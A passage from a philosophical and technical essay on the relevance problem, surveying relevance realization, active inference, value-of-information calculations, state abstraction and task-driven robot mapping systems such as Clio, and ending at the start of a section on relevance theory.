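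This argument shows that relevant things share no intrinsic property, but they could still have the same relation to an agent's goal. Toxicologists, for example, can define a poison by what it does to the animal that swallows it, even though poisons don't share a chemical structure. A definition of relevance could similarly depend on, for instance, whether a fact would change what the agent should do.

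### Efficiency against resilience

In the lecture notes *Ep. 29*, Vervaeke also requires that an explanation of relevance not rely on anything that already judges relevance. This turns the presupposition objection into a condition for a successful explanation. To meet it, he looks for pressures that act on a system without requiring it to understand anything.

He proposes two main ones, efficiency and resilience, in a lecture transcribed as Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. Efficiency favours using a few processes for many jobs and dropping whatever is rarely useful. Resilience favours keeping alternatives in reserve. The two conflict when someone decides what to keep in a kitchen drawer. One good knife does most jobs and takes up little space, while an oyster knife wastes space until there are oysters to open.

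Vervaeke models how such pressures interact on the autonomic nervous system, in which one branch raises the body's arousal and another lowers it. The branches constantly act against each other, and arousal rises or falls with the situation without either branch working out the right level. He calls this opponent processing. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, lists other trade-offs of the same kind: general versus specialised methods, using what already works versus exploring, and focusing on one thing versus spreading effort over several.

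Suppose the tea-making robot has two such tendencies. One puts all its processing into the cup and the pot, and the other makes it look around the kitchen from time to time. The first gets stronger when looking around turns up nothing, and the second gets stronger when the robot almost walks into a child, so nobody has to write a rule for how often to look.

This could explain how widely and how long a system looks, which is part of the relevance problem, but it explains much less about *what* the system looks at. A robot with a perfect balance between the two tendencies could still look only at the colour of the walls. The adjustment also works only if almost hitting a child counts as a bad result, and that depends on a goal. Jaeger and colleagues similarly object that the 2012 account describes an agent that divides its resources among its goals, but doesn't explain where the goals come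 from.

### The argument that algorithms cannot realize relevance

Jaeger and colleagues trace goals to the way living things are built. A cell makes enzymes that drive the reactions that make more enzymes, along with the membrane that holds the cell together. Each part depends on the others, and if production stops, the cell falls apart. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make its own wax.

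Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An organism has to keep making itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it, and it has goals of its own.
2. Relevance depends on such goals, so nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing.
3. Organisms live in a "large world", in which nobody can list in advance the features that might matter. Their problems are therefore ill-defined until they have picked out the features that do.
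4. An algorithm can only work on a well-defined problem, within a description that someone has supplied.
5. So no algorithm can fully capture how organisms turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones.

In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic account, a well-defined problem has a starting state, a goal state, a set of available actions and some constraints. Winning a game of chess fits this definition, but looking after a friend's house for a month doesn't, because nobody could list beforehand everything that would count as looking after it.

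Jaeger and colleagues support the conclusion with a version of Dreyfus's regress, in which choosing the range of features to search through requires another search, whose range must also be chosen. Like Fodor, they don't think shortcuts help, because choosing a shortcut raises the same problem.

In their view, algorithms "never even encounter" the relevance problem. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) explains that a small world has only one frame, so the program never has to choose one. Johannes Jaeger, the Vienna-based philosopher who led the 2024 paper, has kept to this position. In a July 2026 interview for Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he discussed the ability to judge which problem is worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

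### The uses of an engine block

The third premise gets much of its support from an argument about tools. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, point out that a screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block drives a car, but it can also form the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper or crack coconuts on its corners.

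Each use of the block depends on different properties. A paperweight only has to be heavy, while cracking coconuts takes a hard, sharp corner, so the fact that the block makes a good paperweight doesn't imply that it can open coconuts. *The World Is Not a Theorem* adds that the uses have no natural order, so nobody can go through them one by one and be sure of reaching them all. New goals and new objects also keep adding more uses. Roli and colleagues conclude that no list of uses could be complete, and that a program restricted to what it can deduce from its initial description will never discover a new use.

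They imagine a robot whose goal is to open a coconut and which has only an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it might just as easily detect that the block slides to the left when pushed. It has no way to tell which discovery brings it closer to opening the coconut.

This is a serious problem for stored function labels but less of one for algorithms in general. A system can start from the goal, work out that opening a coconut requires a hard edge, and look for an object that has one, without having to deduce one use from another. People probably do something like this when they open a bottle on the edge of a table.

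A program can handle more cases than anyone could list. For example, a short program can test whether any number it receives is prime, even though there are infinitely many primes. Roli and colleagues would answer that "useful for opening coconuts", unlike "prime", has no exact definition. That is true, so a program would need to learn to recognize uses, as a neural network learns to recognize faces without a definition of a face.

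*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) describes a small model that generalizes in this way. In an illustration of the task, the system remembers a large, flat shelf that can be walked on, then sees a large, flat table. It treats the table as walkable too because the two share the relevant visual properties. In simulations, the model generalized simple affordances to new objects, without anyone storing a use for every object, as long as it represented each property separately and could attach that property to any object that had it. However, the modellers supplied the properties, such as size and flatness, so the objection about pre-selected candidates still applies.

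The robot's main difficulty is that it can't tell a useful discovery from a useless one in time. This is the relevance problem, and the impossibility of listing uses doesn't rule out a computational solution to it.

### Whether self-maintenance rules out computation

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises, because they are about what matters *to* a system, while the conclusion is about whether an algorithm could do what the system does. A chess program doesn't want to win, and perhaps nothing is relevant to it, but it still identifies which pieces threaten its king. Even if only living things can have goals of their own, a program might be able to work out which facts bear on those goals.

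Jaeger and colleagues also rely on an argument by the biologist Robert Rosen that a system whose processes all produce one another can have no complete computer model. But Mossio and others turned Rosen's own diagram of such a system into a working program in 2009. Roli and colleagues acknowledge this, and they take Rosen to have meant only that any given model will leave out some of an organism's behaviour. On this reading, a modeller can always extend the model to include what it missed, but the extended model will also be incomplete.

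They compare this with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. The comparison is suggestive, but Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, whereas neither paper identifies a behaviour that no program could produce. A model can also be incomplete without missing anything important. Roli and colleagues note that number theory remains perfectly usable after Gödel because the exceptions are rare in practice, but they don't show that judgements of relevance are among the exceptions.

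The simplest example Jaeger and colleagues give is a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from toxins, which they count as basic relevance realization. They also describe this behaviour as an automatism that evolved by trial and error over countless generations, with few alternatives and very little flexibility. A short program could follow the same rule. If following the rule is enough, then a program can realize relevance in this simple case. Otherwise, the program falls short because it has no life to lose, since it can choose where to swim just as the bacterium does.

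Roli and colleagues offer some evidence from artificial life, a field in which researchers let simulated creatures compete and reproduce. In the simulation Avida, creatures evolved into predators and parasites, but they could exploit a new food source only if the programmers had already made it a possible food. According to Roli and colleagues, such simulations always stop gaining complexity at some level. Their theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if the simulated worlds were too small and poor to reward greater complexity.

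### What a trained network starts from

The fourth premise is true of R1D1, which received its facts and rules in a logical language. Whether it is true of a language model depends on which problem we mean.

The network's training problem is well-defined, because each prediction of the next piece of text gets a score. But a user who asks the model whether to move to another city for a job has not given it a well-defined problem. The question doesn't list the available actions, and the user may not know what outcome they want. The model has to bring in considerations such as rent, friends, an ageing parent or a partner's career, none of which is specified in the training score.

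In 2022, Roli and colleagues answered a version of this reply by arguing that the algorithm and the training data still fix the network's categories implicitly, and that the designers choose what it optimizes. But in that loose sense, a brain has fixed categories too. It receives signals only from the receptors the body has, and evolution shaped which of those signals hurt. Since brains can deal with ill-defined problems despite having fixed inputs and an inherited measure of success, these constraints can't be what prevents a network from doing so.

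They also say that all algorithms operate deductively. Each step of a program does follow from its rules, but its answers needn't follow logically from the information it has. For example, a program can make a guess that turns out to be wrong. So a limit on what a system can deduce doesn't restrict the ideas it can generate.

Roli and colleagues also wrote that AI agents' actions don't arise from the history of their internal organization. A forum post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model has such a history, in the gigabytes of parameters it acquired in training and in the text of the current conversation. This counts against the claim that a model's output depends only on its input. However, Roli and colleagues meant more than memory. An organism's past actions keep it alive, whereas a model's parameters stay on the disk whether its answers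 are good or bad.

That difference is real, and designers do choose what a network learns to do. In both cases, the difference is in where the goals come from.

### Active inference

Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, attempts to express mathematically the idea that relevance comes from an organism's needs. It describes an agent as acting to make its observations match its expectations. These expectations include preferences as well as predictions, so an animal that needs warmth has a model in which being warm is likely.

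The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. Suppose a lizard's model gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" a probability of 0.1. Being warm then has a surprise of about 0.1, and being cold about 2.3. The lizard can reduce its surprise by moving into the sun.

Agents can't usually calculate surprise directly, because they would have to consider every possible hidden cause of what they observe. They can work with a quantity called free energy instead:

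F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] ≥ −ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the agent's current estimate of it, and E_q is the average under that estimate. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low. The agent plans by comparing the free energy it expects from each action.

An agent ignores things through precision weighting. Precision is the inverse of variance, as *Consciousness in active inference* explains, and reflects how reliable the agent takes a signal to be. If one of the lizard's temperature senses has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, the first has four times the precision and gets four times the weight. A signal with very low precision hardly affects the agent. Unlike R2D1, the agent therefore doesn't need to examine the signal and label it irrelevant. According to Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind*, Andersen,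 Miller and Vervaeke consider trade-offs in this weighting central to people's ability to ignore things intelligently.

But a signal can be reliable without being relevant. *Memory formation as selection* distinguishes precision, which is how far to trust a signal, from salience, which is how much the signal matters to the system. Dennett's robot was almost certain that there were no elephants, but that gave it no reason to think about them. Similarly, a robot's most reliable sensor might measure the colour of the walls, even if the colour has no bearing on what the robot needs.

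Defenders can reply that precision works together with the agent's preferences, so a signal matters only if it is reliable and bears on something the agent expects to achieve. That is more plausible, but then the preferences and the model mostly determine what is relevant. *a reply to byrnes on the free energy principle*, a forum post sympathetic to active inference, describes the algorithm as taking a belief about the future as a parameter and acting to fit that belief. If someone swaps the lizard's two probabilities, the lizard will go into the shade under the same mathematics.

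In *What active inference still can't do* (2025), Darius Parvizi-Wayne examines a recent claimed solution to the relevance problem based on active inference, along with earlier attempts, and finds that none adequately explains how agents identify relevant information in new situations. A success would have been strong evidence that active inference is a general theory of cognition. Parvizi-Wayne adds that competing theories haven't solved the problem either, so he doesn't count this failure in their favour.

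### Joining active inference to a theory of life

Friston's mathematics also applies to many things that are not alive. Two pendulums swinging in time can be described as inferring each other's states, although nothing matters to a pendulum. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, accept this and conclude that active inference needs to be supplemented by enactive theory, which holds that organisms create meaning through the activity that keeps them alive.

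According to enactive theory, a system that has both *autonomy* and *adaptivity* has a point of view from which things can go well or badly. A system has autonomy if its processes sustain one another and would break down otherwise, as in a cell. It has adaptivity if it regulates its dealings with the world to avoid conditions that would destroy it. Kiverstein and colleagues think such an agent doesn't have to work out what is relevant from everything it knows, because it already perceives the world in terms of its needs.

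Engineers have found it hard to build robots with anything like a metabolism. The alternative is to build robots with self-sustaining habits, in which each pattern of sensing and moving helps create the conditions for its own repetition. Kiverstein and colleagues hope to model this with what they call adaptive active inference, in which a system, unlike a pendulum, chooses actions by their expected free energy. Tschantz and others simulated a bacterium that does this, and it learned to swim up a chemical gradient.

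Critics, including Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), doubt that the two theories fit together. One objection is that living things change in open-ended ways, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly, while a system described by Friston's mathematics keeps returning to a steady state and so loses its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems never fully settle into any one state, and that these could retain their history. Aguilera and colleagues object that the mathematics holds only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent has to be the more active of the two. The reply is that the mathematics may still describe such agents approximately.

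Both replies are more proposals than results. Kiverstein and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built the formal models that the first reply requires. The two theories do have clear roles, though. Enactive theory explains why anything matters to the agent, and active inference is meant to make this calculable.

### Reynolds and the missing hypothesis

Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, applies Dreyfus's criticism to predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference. These theories have abandoned the rules and symbols that Dreyfus attacked, and he had left open that some other kind of model might succeed. But many of their supporters want to explain all thinking as the reduction of prediction error, and Reynolds identifies three things that are hard to explain this way. The first is how a body gives an animal a "here" and a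 "now", so that it feels safe from a nearby predator when a river separates them. The second is how habits let people switch between activities, as when someone mending a fence hears the washing machine finish. The third is how people come up with hypotheses.

Reynolds illustrates the last of these with Sherlock Holmes. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", a woman dies in a locked bedroom. Holmes notices a ventilator and thinks of a snake, because he knows what a snake's body can do. Philosophers call this step abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain the facts.

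Predictive theories rely on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. The rule can make a snake more or less likely only if the snake is already one of the hypotheses, because multiplying a prior of zero always gives zero. Roli and colleagues make the same point with a Bayesian program that keeps improving engine blocks as paperweights but never arrives at using them to crack coconuts.

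A defender could give Holmes a model that builds hypotheses out of parts, such as animals, openings and ways to kill. The snake would then have some small probability even if no one had listed it, but Holmes would still have a huge number of combinations to consider in one night. Reynolds considers several other replies, including that relevance is precision weighting and that the whole organism, not just its brain, is the model. He is sympathetic to the second. But he thinks defenders who give these replies generally concede his point, because they add something to prediction and inference to make the theory work.

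### From a need to a fact

Grounding relevance in an organism's needs is a good reply to two forms of the presupposition objection. If "relevant" means "bearing on whether the organism stays alive", the definition isn't circular, because staying alive can be defined without mentioning relevance. The regress of selection also stops, because a hungry animal doesn't need a further selector to make food matter to it. But the definition is too narrow, since people also care about chess problems and the feelings of characters in novels, and widening it to whatever the organism cares about would make it circular again.

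Pre-selected candidates are a harder case. Natural selection explains the rabbit's preferences without anyone having judged what was relevant. In an artificial agent built on active inference, however, a designer usually writes the preferred observations into the model. Some researchers try to avoid this by building robots that sustain their own habits, but a habit can sustain itself without benefiting its owner, as smoking does.

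An agent's own needs determine what it is after, but not which facts bear on getting it. A moth has as much at stake as any living thing, yet it circles a lamp until it dies. The bettor at the racetrack may badly need the money, but that doesn't make it easier to think of the goldenrod. If R1 had been alive, the bomb would have mattered to it as much as anything could, and it would still have had to work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

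## Relevance as what would change the decision

Knowing about the bomb or the goldenrod would have changed a decision, even if relevant things have no properties in common, as Vervaeke argued. If R1 had taken the bomb into account, it would have lifted the battery off the wagon instead of pulling the wagon out. A bettor who knew about the goldenrod would have backed another horse. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, call a fact relevant if learning it could change what the agent should do.

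### Conditional independence

Statisticians have a simpler definition, which covers irrelevance. A feature X is irrelevant to an outcome Y, given what the agent already knows (Z), if

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z)

The left side is the probability of Y given both X and Z, and the right side is its probability given Z alone. If the two are equal, Y is conditionally independent of X given Z, so an agent that already knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. When the tea-making robot is about to pour, for example, learning that the teapot is brown doesn't change the probability of a spill, but learning that the cup is cracked does.

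Whether a feature is relevant depends on what else the agent knows. A damp ring on the shelf suggests the cup leaks, but a robot that has already seen the crack in the cup learns nothing more from the ring. In an example from *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013), an agent observes five variables before making a choice but needs only one, because the others add nothing once it knows that one.

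Extra knowledge can also make a feature relevant. Suppose two switches control a hall light, and each is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on unless you also know the position of the other, and then you can be certain. A system that tested the switches separately would discard both, as it might discard the goldenrod and the jockey's allergy.

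Conditional independence doesn't involve a goal, however. A crack makes a stain on the tablecloth more likely whether or not anyone minds stains.

### The value of information

To bring in the goal, we can give each outcome a score U and ask how much better the agent could expect to do if it learned X before acting. This is the value of information, a definition that *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) credits to a 1966 paper by Howard:

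VOI(X) = E_X[max_a E(U | a, X)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an action and E is a probability-weighted average. In the first term, the agent learns X and then takes the best action given what it learned. In the second, it chooses without knowing X.

Suppose the cup has a 0.1 probability of being cracked. Pouring scores 10 if the cup is sound and −20 if it is cracked. Fetching another cup scores 6 either way.

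| What the robot does | Sound cup (0.9) | Cracked cup (0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pours without looking | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Fetches another cup | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Looks, then chooses | 10 | 6 | 9.6 |

If the robot doesn't look, its best choice is to pour, for an expected score of 7. If it looks first, it pours into a sound cup and replaces a cracked one, which raises the expected score to 9.6. Knowing whether the cup is cracked is therefore worth 2.6. Knowing the teapot's colour is worth 0, because the robot would pour whatever the colour.

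The value of information is never negative for an agent that reasons perfectly, since it can always ignore what it learns. It is positive only if no single action is best whatever the agent finds out. So learning even a very harmful fact can have no value. Suppose the only other cup is at a neighbour's house and fetching it scores −25. The robot should then pour whether or not its cup is cracked, so knowing about the crack wouldn't help, even though the crack lowers its score by 30 points.

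### Relevant but not worth checking

If only one cup in a hundred is cracked, and fetching another scores 6 again, pouring without looking has an expected score of 9.7. Looking first raises it to 9.96, so the information is worth 0.26. If picking up the cup to inspect it lowers the score by 0.5, the robot should pour without looking. A crack is still as relevant to the outcome as before, since pouring into a cracked cup still scores −20, but it is not worth checking for.

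With these scores, looking is worth a deduction of 0.5 if the probability of a crack is between about 2 and 87.5 per cent. The robot should pour without looking below that range and fetch another cup without looking above it. The information is worth most, about 3.5, when the probability is 13.3 per cent, because pouring and fetching are then equally good.

If the robot already knows that the cup is cracked, looking is worth nothing, even though the crack determines what it should do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) therefore separates the observations an agent should use from the further facts it has an incentive to find out. R1 had no need to find out about the bomb, because the fact was already in its memory. The formula doesn't include the time needed to work out which facts to retrieve from memory, even if retrieving each one is treated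 as another kind of look that takes time.

A designer can sometimes rule out an observation without any numbers. Howard and colleagues introduced influence diagrams in the 1970s. As *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains, these represent a decision problem as a graph. Arrows show what affects what and what the agent knows when it acts. If nothing connects the teapot's colour to the score, the colour is worthless whatever the probabilities are. Nilsson and Lauritzen's 2000 test removes such observations one at a time, because removing one can show that another is useless too. The test goes through every candidate, as R2D1 does, but a designer could run it before the robot starts work.

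### Merging states

A robot usually has to make a series of choices, and a feature that makes no difference now may matter later. Researchers often model such problems as Markov decision processes. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state u with probability P(u | s, a). State abstraction simplifies the problem by merging states that differ only in unimportant ways.

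A strict form of this is bisimulation. According to the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states s and s′ can be in the same group only if, for every action a and every group C:

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′, a)

The first condition is that each action earns the same reward in both states. The second is that each action has the same probability of leading to any given group of states, whichever of the two states it is taken in.

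Two kitchens that differ only in the colour of the teapot meet both conditions, so the robot can treat them as the same. A kitchen with an intact cup and one with a cracked cup fail the first condition once the tea is ready, because pouring earns different rewards. While the pot is empty, tilting it over either cup earns the same reward. But filling the pot leads to states in which the crack matters, so the two kitchens fail the second condition and the robot still can't treat them as the same.

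The robot can then plan as if the ignored features did not exist. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), two views of a room count as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs. *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (2022) points out that mistakes about the ignored features also do no harm, so a robot that misjudges the position of an irrelevant bystander performs just as well.

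Bisimulation keeps some features that have no value of information. If the only other cup is at the neighbour's, the robot should pour whether or not its own cup is cracked, but bisimulation still separates the cracked cup from the sound one because pouring earns different rewards. Exact bisimulation is also infeasible in complex environments, according to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), which instead uses bisimulation as a guide for training a network to ignore distracting backgrounds.

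### Clio and the information bottleneck

A robot with a camera first has to decide what counts as an object. *Clio* (Maggio, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a piano. A robot moving the piano across the room can treat it as one large object, but a robot playing it has to distinguish the keys, and one tuning it has to distinguish the strings and tuning pins as well.

Clio, a mapping system developed at MIT, chooses the level of detail from a list of tasks in ordinary language. It uses the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what it reveals about something else. Clio looks for the grouping that minimizes

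I(X; X̃) − β I(X̃; Y)

X stands for the small pieces the system first divides the scene into, X̃ for the objects on the finished map, and Y for the tasks. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much detail the map keeps, and the second measures how informative the map is about the tasks. A larger β makes the system keep more detail relevant to the tasks.

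Clio first uses a network to cut each camera image into pieces without naming them. Another network, CLIP, scores how well each piece matches the wording of each task. If a piece scores below 0.23 on every task, Clio assigns it to a "null task" for irrelevant things. It then merges neighbouring pieces, starting with those whose scores are most alike, and stops when another merge would lose too much information about the tasks. Given the task "get condiment packets", Clio mapped a pile of sauces as one object. When the tasks named particular sauces, it split the pile by type.

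Maggio and colleagues tested Clio in three real scenes, in which they had marked the objects that the tasks required:

| Scene | Pieces before grouping | Objects on Clio's map | Required objects found before grouping | Required objects found by Clio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubicle | 1,070 | 92 | 72% | 89% |
| Office | 1,883 | 49 | 70% | 55% |
| Apartment | 1,694 | 99 | 35% | 35% |

The maps became much smaller, and a larger share of Clio's detections were correct in all three scenes. But in the office, Clio lost some of the objects it needed. A four-legged robot called Spot also used Clio, and picked up the requested object in 57 per cent of 21 attempts. Clio selected the wrong object only once, and many of the other failures came from navigation or grasping.

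Clio's measure of relevance differs from the value of information. Clio keeps information that helps identify which task a piece belongs to, which may not be the information the robot needs to carry out the task. Maggio and colleagues note that Clio might merge a fork and a knife because both are about equally relevant to setting a table, even though the robot has to put them in different places. Dennett's bomb could cause a worse problem, because a bomb isn't very similar to "fetch the battery" and Clio might well assign it to the null task.

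### Clio's successors

The information bottleneck needs probabilities, which CLIP's scores are not. *Bayesian Fields* (Maggio and Carlone, 2025) converts the scores using Bayes' rule. In a comparison of images with captions, matching pairs averaged 0.243 and mismatched pairs 0.092, so a higher score makes a match more likely. However, pieces of Clio's apartment scene averaged 0.20 when compared with unrelated tasks. That score would be unusually high for a mismatched caption but is ordinary for an irrelevant object in the apartment, so how likely a match is at a given score depends on the setting.

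A user may also give the robot a task that names no objects, such as "prepare for dinner". The robot needs to know the steps to work out which objects matter, but the right steps depend on what is in the room. This resembles Dreyfus's circularity of relevance. In *ASHiTA* (Chang, Fermoselle and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests steps, the system builds a map for them, the model revises the steps to fit the map, and the process repeats. Neither the steps nor the map has to be right at the start. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their map-building method can settle on different results depending on where it starts, so a bad first guess may have lasting effects.

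Clio needs its list of tasks before it makes the map. *FOUND-IT* (Maggio, Gorlo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the same MIT laboratory that stores selected camera images and picks out objects only when someone asks for them, which takes about a tenth of a second. Shown a heart made of metal washers, the system can return one heart or 45 washers, depending on the question. On Clio's own scenes, it found 89 per cent of the required objects in the cubicle, 70 per cent in the office and 66 per cent in the apartment, equalling or beating the version of Clio in the table in all three. Maggio and colleagues attribute some of the older systems' errors to the information bottleneck, which they call brittle because it can merge too much or too little.

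Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the requests. The researchers removed words such as "get" and added phrases such as "pile of" when they wanted the whole pile. The person making the request had therefore already chosen the level of detail, which Clio was supposed to work out from the task.

FOUND-IT can also work with a language model that selects what to look for. On a benchmark that requires finding the object needed for a described task, this combination succeeded 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for ASHiTA. The language model determines much of what counts as relevant here, and the map supplies the information it requests.

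### Robots that help people

A separate MIT group led by Kamal Youcef-Toumi uses a language model more directly. Zhang and Huang (2024), two of his students, score the relevance of an object x as

R(x) = P(x | objective)

They define this as the probability that something is relevant, given the person's objective. The language model GPT-4o supplies the probabilities, and the threshold for relevance is 0.2. In their tests, 99 per cent of the things the system selected were relevant, and it selected 94 per cent of the relevant things. The robot had to ask about three quarters fewer questions, and planning time fell by about 79 per cent. According to MIT News, the group is exploring uses in factories and warehouses.

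In a second paper, the robot also has to guess the objective. Zhang, Huang and Youcef-Toumi (2024), in *Relevance-driven Decision Making for Safer and More Efficient Human Robot Collaboration*, give a language model a list of the objects in a kitchen and the ones a person has already picked up. The model predicts what the person is making and which objects they will need next. They tested this on records of people preparing breakfast:

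| Share of the person's steps shown | Correct objective | Correct relevant objects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 77% |
| 50% | 82% | 94% |
| 75% | 90% | 96% |

The model identified the relevant objects more accurately than the person's objective. When the objective was to make fried eggs, the model identified it only 28 per cent of the time, even after three quarters of the steps, because it confused fried eggs with other egg dishes. It still identified the relevant objects 88 per cent of the time, because those dishes need much the same things. For a robot that only has to pass the eggs and the pan, information about which dish the person is making has little or no value.

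The second paper also reports 64 per cent fewer simulated runs with a collision between the robot and the person's hand. The robot in the comparison had the same relevant objects and lacked only the new collision-avoidance method, so this improvement is not evidence for the relevance scores.

### What the definitions take as given

The value of information avoids the first form of the presupposition objection because its formula contains only actions, probabilities and scores, which we can define without referring to relevance. Bisimulation avoids it for the same reason. Zhang and Huang's formula doesn't avoid it, since it defines relevance as the probability of being relevant. Their robot can still work well, but only because GPT-4o has already learned something about which objects people need.

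The objection about pre-selected candidates applies more strongly to all these definitions, because someone or something has to supply the variables, the probabilities and the goal.

A calculation can only value information about variables that are in the model. Knowing where the bomb is has enormous value if R1's model of the room includes the bomb and its place on the wagon. If the model omits the bomb, that value is undefined rather than zero, so there is no warning that anything is missing. State abstraction has the same problem, since its methods, according to *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026), differ mainly in "what information is treated as important".

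Wrong probabilities are just as damaging. If one cup in ten is cracked but the robot estimates one in a thousand, it will calculate the value of looking as 0.026 instead of 2.6 and pour without checking the cup.

Relevance changes with the scores. If the host wants the teapot to match the cups, its colour becomes relevant. If the scores leave out something people care about, the robot has no reason to look for it. A robot may also have no useful scores to learn from. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that bisimulation methods may struggle when rewards are rare or unavailable.

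A designer doesn't have to specify all this by hand. Networks can learn from camera images which differences affect their rewards, and language models can suggest objects that no one listed. This weakens the objection about pre-selected candidates, but the explanation of how the system finds relevant things then lies in what it learned, which the formulas don't describe.

### Judging whether a selection is right

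The definitions provide a standard for judging a selection of facts, even if they don't explain how to find the relevant ones. By that standard, R1 went wrong by ignoring a fact that should have changed its plan, and R1D1 by spending its time on facts that could not have changed its decision. We can make these judgements without knowing how either robot works, so the same standard applies to a person, a rabbit or a language model. It also makes disagreements easier to resolve, because two people who disagree about whether to check the cup can work out whether they differ about how common cracks are, how bad a spill would be or what else the robot could do.

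We can apply the standard using the robot's own probabilities, to judge whether its selection was reasonable given what it believed, or using the true probabilities, to judge whether the selection was right. If the robot wrongly thinks cracks are very rare, its selection is reasonable given that belief but still wrong.

In *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning*, Sakçak and Verdoja (2026) work out such a standard for robots that plan with simplified maps. A simplified map is good enough for a task if it determines the result of each action and shows whether the robot has completed the task. Any plan that succeeds on the simplified map will then also succeed on the full one.

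Their example is a robot that has to carry a mug from a table to a desk without entering one forbidden area. The full map has six areas, and they consider four ways to simplify it:

- A map without the desk fails because it can't show whether the mug has reached the desk.
- A map that keeps the desk but merges all six areas fails because it can't show whether the robot is close enough to pick up the mug.
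- A map that separates only the area with the mug and the area with the desk fails because it can't show whether the robot passed through the forbidden area.
- A map that also separates the forbidden area, and merges the other three, meets both conditions.

The third map includes every object the robot needs to handle, but it fails because it leaves out a place the robot must avoid. A list of useful objects would not reveal this kind of omission.

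Sakçak and Verdoja suggest checking a simplified map by searching for a counterexample, a pair of action sequences that look identical on the map even though only one completes the task. For the third map, a route through the forbidden area and a route around it would be such a pair. Their framework so far covers only actions whose results are certain and plans fixed in advance. The search also compares the simplified map only with the full map. If the full map of R1's room showed the battery and the wagon but not the bomb, a simplified version could pass the check, and R1 would still pull the wagon out with the bomb on it.

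## Deciding what to consider when thinking is costly

A robot saves no effort by simplifying its map if it first has to compare every possible simplification with the full map. Suppose a scene contains 20 objects, and the map can include or omit each one. That allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible maps. If planning with each map took a thousandth of a second, the robot would need more than 17 minutes to try them all, but only a thousandth of a second to plan with the full map.

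A cleverer search would try fewer models but would still have to score them. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring a simplification exactly means comparing its results with the full model's. Finding the best simplification therefore takes more work than using the full model. Calculating the value of information for every fact the robot might look up would be just as self-defeating.

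### Effect and effort

Sperber and Wilson developed relevance theory in the 1980s to explain how people understand one another. Their definition of relevance takes mental effort into account. *Testing the cognitive and communicative principles of relevance* (Van der Henst and Sperber, 2004) explains that information is relevant to someone if combining it with what they already assume improves their knowledge, for example by leading to a new conclusion, confirming something uncertain or correcting a mistake. Other things being equal, information is more relevant when it improves knowledge more and takes less mental effort to process.

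Suppose you want to catch the next train to Bordeaux. "The next train is at 3:24" is more relevant than "the next train is after 3", because you can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "the next train is 36 minutes before 4", which has the same consequences but makes you do a subtraction.

Decision theorists would call a crack in a cup relevant even if it wasn't worth checking for. Sperber and Wilson define relevance so that the effort of checking makes the crack less relevant. For them, information can also be relevant because it improves someone's knowledge, whether or not it leads to a better decision.

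The theory can explain why people, unlike Dennett's R1D1, don't keep drawing useless conclusions. When asked what follows from "A is taller than B" and "A is taller than C", some people answer that nothing does, although it obviously follows that A is taller than both. Van der Henst and Sperber suggest that these people mean that nothing *worth concluding* follows, since they expected to learn whether B is taller than C.

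Sperber and Wilson use a similar argument against Fodor's fridgeons. When the fridge is on, every particle is a fridgeon, but nothing further follows from that. If you learn that some food has been in the fridge, you can conclude that it will keep longer and taste different, and these conclusions have consequences of their own.

### The reply to Fodor

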